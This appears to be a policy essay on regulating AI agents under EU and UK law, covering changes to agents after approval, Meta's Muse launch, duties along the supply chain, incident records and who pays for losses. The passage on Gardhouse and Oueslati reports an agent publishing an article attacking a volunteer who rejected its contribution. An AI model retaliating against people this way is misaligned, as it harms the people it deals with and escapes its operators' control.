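An agent with access to a public directory of MCP servers can gain a tool mid-task, without anyone releasing an update. Suppose a shop's customer-service agent gets a question about paying in instalments, finds a credit-scoring service and calls it. *AI Agents under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) classifies common types of agent by what they do. A customer-service agent is ordinarily subject to transparency and data protection duties, but counts as high-risk if it feeds into credit or insurance decisions. The shop's agent may therefore have become high-risk when it called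 the credit-scoring service.

The definition of substantial modification is hard to apply to an agent that chooses its own tools. If the provider foresaw that the agent would do this, the original approval could cover tools that nobody had examined. But if every new tool counts as an unforeseen change, the provider might have to consider a new assessment several times a day.

Nannini and colleagues conclude that high-risk agents whose behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace cannot currently meet the act's essential requirements. They advise providers to start with an exhaustive inventory of the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and affected people. A provider cannot complete that inventory if the agent can use any tool. The provider therefore has to restrict the tools, for example by allowing those that read public web pages and blocking those that read credit records,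 and enforce the restriction in software outside the model. The agent will then sometimes fail at tasks it could have done with a blocked tool.

### Approving a range of changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) faces a similar problem with medical software, which manufacturers often want to retrain as they collect more data. Since a 2022 change in the law, a manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan with its application to sell a device. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it describes without applying again.

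FDA guidance recommends three parts for such a plan. The manufacturer describes the specific changes it intends to make. It then sets out a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them, including the results a new version must achieve. Finally, it assesses the benefits and risks, including how the changes could affect one another.

The plan for a program that flags possible strokes on brain scans might allow retraining on scans from new hospitals if the program still detects at least 95% of strokes in a fixed test and raises no more false alarms than before. A retrained version that detects 94% could not be released under the plan. A version that recommends treatment would need a new application, because it would do a different job.

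Under a related rule in the AI Act, changes to a high-risk system that continues to learn after sale do not count as substantial modifications if the provider determined and documented them at the initial assessment. But the FDA reviews the plan before the manufacturer can rely on it. Most providers of high-risk systems in the areas listed in Annex III will do their own assessments under the AI Act, so outsiders might not see the list of permitted changes until something has gone wrong.

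Advance approval works well when a change is narrow and a fixed test can detect its harmful effects. The household assistant's seller could write a plan for supporting new invoice formats, with a required accuracy for each. A plan to "add useful tools" would be much weaker, because the danger of a tool depends on what else is connected to the assistant. A plan should therefore limit combinations of tools as well as individual changes.

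### The launch of Muse in the UK

Meta launched Muse, its personal AI agent, in the UK on 24 November 2026. Muse can read a user's email, shop and fill in forms, and it keeps working after the user closes the app. Other companies supply parts of it. Meta's *Introducing Muse in the UK* (2026) explains that users can pay through Stripe's Link or Shopify's Shop Pay. Retailers also provide connectors, and where a shop has none, Muse uses the shop's website.

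Eight days before the launch, the UK's competition, financial, data protection and communications regulators published the DRCF's letter to ministers, *Joint Letter on Personal AI Agents* (2026). The Legal 500's *Meta’s Muse And The Regulation Of AI Agents In The UK* (2026) reports that the regulators expect companies to contact them early, meet the applicable requirements before launch and assess later product changes against the same requirements. They also want to hear early from businesses, including banks and telecoms companies, that plan to work with agent providers.

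Meta changed its consumer terms after talks with the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA). The CMA's chief executive, Sarah Cardell, says in LBC's *Regulators issue warnings after UK brands sign up to Meta’s AI assistant* that the changes made the terms fairer, and that the CMA now needs to examine how Muse works in practice. Meta also agreed to a voluntary monitoring and reporting scheme with the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator. The ICO's *Statement on UK launch of Meta Muse* (2026) says the scheme will let the ICO scrutinise the technology, the user experience and feedback as the product develops, but does not specify which changes Meta has to report, or when.

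These arrangements reflect the need for checks after launch as well as at launch. But a voluntary scheme depends on Meta's continued cooperation, and a change could reach users before a regulator has assessed it. The ICO and CMA can still enforce the law afterwards.

Users can also change Muse themselves. Meta's *Muse Now Available in the UK* (2026) says that Muse needs approval for every purchase, but that users can let it do some other tasks without asking and choose how long that permission lasts. One user's Muse may therefore have much less human oversight than another's, so an assessment should cover the least restrictive settings a user can select. Meta also runs a separate security agent that checks Muse's actions and outgoing information against the user's permissions. This agent can catch actions the user never allowed, but it may miss harmful actions that an overly broad permission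 allows.

The Legal 500 suggests that an update may need a new legal assessment if it adds a data source, allows a new action or reduces human oversight, even if the product's purpose stays the same. The table applies this test to some possible changes to Muse and adds two changes that the test could miss.

| Possible change | What is new | Reasonable response |
|---|---|---|
| Another retailer's connector, with the same functions as existing ones | One more supplier | Standard tests and a check of the supplier |
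| Access to bank statements | Data | Check for licensing and data protection duties, and test for leaks |
| Requesting refunds as well as checking orders | Action | Get the retailer's approval and test with false refund claims |
| Purchases under £20 without approval | Oversight | Reassess the payment system, including a limit on total spending |
| A new version of the underlying model | Capability and propensity | Repeat the tests of the complete system |
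| Ten times more tokens per task | Capability | Repeat the tests of the most capable configuration |

The changes in the last two rows add no connection or permission, but earlier experiments found that both can greatly alter what an agent does.

Data access deserves a separate check, as an incident before the launch shows. The Paypers' *Meta brings Muse AI agent to the UK with retail partners* (2026) describes a Reuters report that Muse delivered a message containing random bank account balances while Meta's staff were using it. A bug that Meta has since fixed apparently caused most of the problems Reuters reported. The UK version has no access to bank accounts, so it would have fewer real balances to reveal if a similar bug returned.

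### Duties from the model developer to the deployer

The AI Act divides duties among the companies that build and use an agent. The table covers a high-risk system, such as one that ranks job applicants.

| Party | Main duties under the AI Act | What it may not know |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Document the model for companies that build on it, and manage systemic risk where relevant | Which tools and data a customer will connect |
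| System provider | Assess the system, manage its risks and monitor it after sale | Why the model behaves as it does, and how each customer works |
| Tool supplier | Agree in writing what help it will give the provider | What the rest of the system does |
| Deployer | Follow the instructions, assign human oversight, monitor use and keep logs | The limits of the model and tools |

This creates a many-hands problem, in which several organisations contribute to a harm and none has enough knowledge or control to answer for all of it. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that requiring companies to disclose information does not solve it. Each company could accurately describe its own part while nobody examined the combination.

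*The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents* (Gardhouse and Oueslati, 2026) reports that an agent using OpenClaw, the open-source assistant, wrote and published an article attacking a volunteer who had rejected its software contribution. The model's developer, the people who wrote OpenClaw and the person who set up the agent each controlled something that made this possible. The paper also points out that the EU AI Act requires only model providers to address misuse, while agent providers have general cybersecurity duties. It is even less clear who must deal with harm that arises when several agents interact and no single output is harmful.

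### Article 25 and the company that changes a system

Under Article 25, a company takes on the duties of a high-risk system's provider if it puts its own name on the system, substantially modifies it, or changes the purpose of another system in a way that makes that system high-risk. For example, a consultancy that buys a general office assistant and sells it to employers for ranking applicants becomes the provider of the recruitment system.

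The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the rules for the original provider, which is no longer the provider of that specific system but must cooperate with the new one. Where relevant, it must supply enough technical documentation to assess compliance, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted technical access for testing. The consultancy might learn, for example, that the assistant often confuses applicants with similar names, which it could otherwise discover only after rejecting the wrong person.

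The original provider has no duty to cooperate if it has "clearly specified" that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. This is fair to a company that sold a product for one purpose and could not control a customer who ignored the terms. But it also gives every seller of a general assistant a reason to include such a statement. A consultancy that ignored the statement would still take on the provider's duties, but would have no right under Article 25 to the information it needs to meet them.

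The exception sets aside the whole paragraph, including the sentence that releases the original provider from its role, although the explanation it gives mentions only the duties to cooperate and hand over documents. Read literally, the exception could deny that release to a company that forbids high-risk use. Lawmakers probably did not intend this, and the Commission should clarify it in its guidelines.

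Under the Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk classification, a disclaimer has no effect if the provider's other materials contradict it. A regulator could apply the same standard to the phrase "clearly specified", which would prevent a company from advertising its assistant to recruiters and then refusing to help them. These duties come into force with the rest of the high-risk rules, in December 2027 at the earliest.

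### Why tool suppliers are reached mostly by contract

A payment connector may simply pass an amount and an account number to a bank. It is neither a general-purpose model nor, by itself, an AI system, so its maker may be neither a model provider nor a system provider. The maker also isn't a deployer, because it doesn't use the assistant.

The act applies to such a company mainly through Article 25(4). The provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of a tool, component, service or model used in it must have a written agreement specifying the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply with the act. The companies decide the details, so a large supplier may be able to offer a small provider very little.

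The requirement exempts publicly available tools released under a free and open-source licence, but not general-purpose models. Without this exemption, a volunteer who published a calendar connector might need a contract with every company that used it. But many agent tools are open source, so a provider may have to inspect their code or pay someone to maintain it.

The rule also depends on the provider knowing its suppliers. An agent that finds a tool in a public directory may call it before the agent's provider and the tool's supplier know of each other. A provider of a high-risk agent can avoid this by allowing only tools that are already covered by an agreement or qualify for the exemption.

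The Legal 500 recommends contracts that state which data an agent may access, which actions it may take and which changes require notice, tests or approval. A retailer could let Muse check an order's status but require separate approval before it requests a refund. The contract should also specify who can suspend a feature and what happens to actions in progress. If the retailer switches off refunds while 50 requests are pending, those customers need to know whether they will get their money.

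Contracts bind only the companies that sign them, so a stranger whose private email ends up in an agent's memory has no contract to enforce. Other laws fill part of this gap. Data protection law can cover the email, and the EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for many digital products, which can include commercial tools.

### Records that can reconstruct a failure

Suppose the assistant sends the family's €900 rent to the wrong account. The mistake could have started in an email, the memory, the model, the payment tool or the bank's systems, and each company has only part of the evidence.

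| Who keeps the record | What it should contain |
|---|---|
| Assistant's seller | Versions of the model, scaffold and tools; permissions in force; the model's full input, with the source of each saved note |
| Model host | Time, model version and exact output |
| Payment toolmaker | The instruction it received and the instruction it sent |
| Bank | The account number it received, how it verified the instruction and the result of any name check |
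| Operator of the approval screen | What the screen showed, who approved it and when |

Investigators can then compare the account number at each step. If the model output the landlord's real number but the tool sent a different one, they should examine the tool and the software connecting it to the model. If the model output the wrong number, they can trace the saved note back to the email it came from. Every record needs the same task reference, or investigators may be unable to match the records.

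Meta says Muse keeps a full record of what it has done, what it plans to do and which permissions the user has approved. That record is useful, but investigating a disputed purchase could also require records from the retailer and the payment company.

The record of a memory note's origin should last at least as long as the note and any copies of it. The AI Act requires deployers of high-risk systems to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. If a false note entered the memory in March and affected a payment in November, a deployer that kept logs for only six months would have deleted the entry showing where the note came from.

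A complete record of the household assistant would contain much of the family's mail. InfoCom's *Έξι τράπεζες προτείνουν πέντε αρχές για ασφαλείς αγορές μέσω agentic AI* (2026) describes voluntary principles from six banks. The banks want auditable records of a customer's instructions, authentication and intent, but would limit each company to the data it needs. For many comparisons, the companies could exchange coded fingerprints of the account number. Matching fingerprints would show that the number had not changed, without revealing the family's correspondence. But to replay the model's decision, investigators would need the full input, as Anthropic did when it studied its models' attacks.

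An incident report should include details that may be missing from the logs: what harm occurred, what stopped it getting worse, what had changed since the last assessment and which other customers use the same configuration. Near misses can reveal a fault before anyone loses money. If someone notices the wrong account number on the approval screen, the payment stops, but the false note may still be in other families' assistants. Legal 500 reports that the UK Financial Conduct Authority plans to extend its major-incident rules to significant AI failures and near misses.

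### One responsible party or several

UK regulators hold companies responsible for the AI agents they deploy, however autonomous those agents are, according to a summary by the law firm Lewis Silkin, *Digital Regulators Looking At Agentic Commerce* (2026). In regulated financial firms, senior managers share that responsibility, according to The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms*. Neither rule determines how much a supplier should repay the company that deployed the agent after a loss.

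PYMNTS's *Banks Say Consumers Unsure AI Agents Are on Their Side* (2026) quotes the six banks' complaints about "unclear and inefficient allocation of liability" and dispute procedures that leave out some of the parties. The banks want liability to reflect where the risks and errors enter. They have an interest in this, since banks often have to refund customers for payments that went wrong elsewhere. The principle is still sensible if companies can find out, at reasonable cost, where the error entered.

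Making one party liable for every loss is much simpler for the family, who could claim from the assistant's seller without proving whether the model or the tool was at fault. The seller would also have a strong reason to choose safe components. Suppose a name check in the payment tool costs €3 a year per household and prevents €6 in expected losses. A seller that pays for every loss gains by paying the toolmaker to add the check.

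Now suppose four companies split every loss equally. The check would save the toolmaker only a quarter of €6, or €1.50, so it would have no financial reason to spend €3. In general, a company that pays a share q of the losses gains from a precaution only if

q × ΔL > c,

where ΔL is the reduction in expected losses and c is the cost. Fixed shares, including the Shapley shares calculated earlier, can therefore discourage precautions that are worth their cost to everyone together.

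Dividing liability by control avoids this if the toolmaker pays in full for losses that its name check would have prevented. But companies may spend years arguing about control, and a legal dispute over €900 can easily cost more than €900. Many failures also require several mistakes. The loss may have happened because the assistant saved the false note, the tool lacked a name check and the approval screen hid the account number, in which case any one of three companies could have prevented it.

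A single responsible party also needs enough money and bargaining power. A start-up with €50,000 in assets can't pay €1 million in claims, so the threat of liability affects it less than it should unless the law requires insurance. The start-up may also have to accept a large model developer's standard terms. If those terms exclude liability, the developer has little financial reason to fix a fault that only it can fix. Gardhouse and colleagues note that some software companies have shifted risk management onto end users, which can make risk management less effective when those users have no practical control.

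The law can decide separately who pays the victim first and who finally bears the cost. Since October 2024, UK banks have generally had to refund customers tricked into making certain bank transfers, up to £85,000 per claim, with the receiving bank paying half. Customers don't have to investigate the receiving bank. But the even split can weaken each bank's incentive to prevent fraud, and the scheme charges nothing to a platform where the fraudster found the victim.

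The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. An injured person can claim from the maker of the finished product or, in many cases, the maker of a defective component. If both are liable, either may have to pay the full amount and then seek a contribution from the other. A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control can be liable as its manufacturer. The directive covers injuries, property damage and some loss of data, but not purely financial losses such as the misdirected rent.

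For consumer agents, it is probably best to make the seller pay first and then recover the money from whichever supplier controlled the failure. Suppliers should not be able to exclude that liability through standard terms. A company that can't produce the required records should have to prove that its part was not responsible, which would give every supplier a reason to keep them. Under a similar rule in the directive, a court presumes that a product was defective if the defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence.

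This doesn't work for the lock that the family bought separately, because nobody sold the combined system. The assistant's seller could still be liable if it advertised that the assistant could control any lock, and the lock's maker could be liable if the lock accepted commands to open without checking who sent them. If both companies had clearly warned against the connection and their products had blocked it by default, the family would have a much weaker claim.
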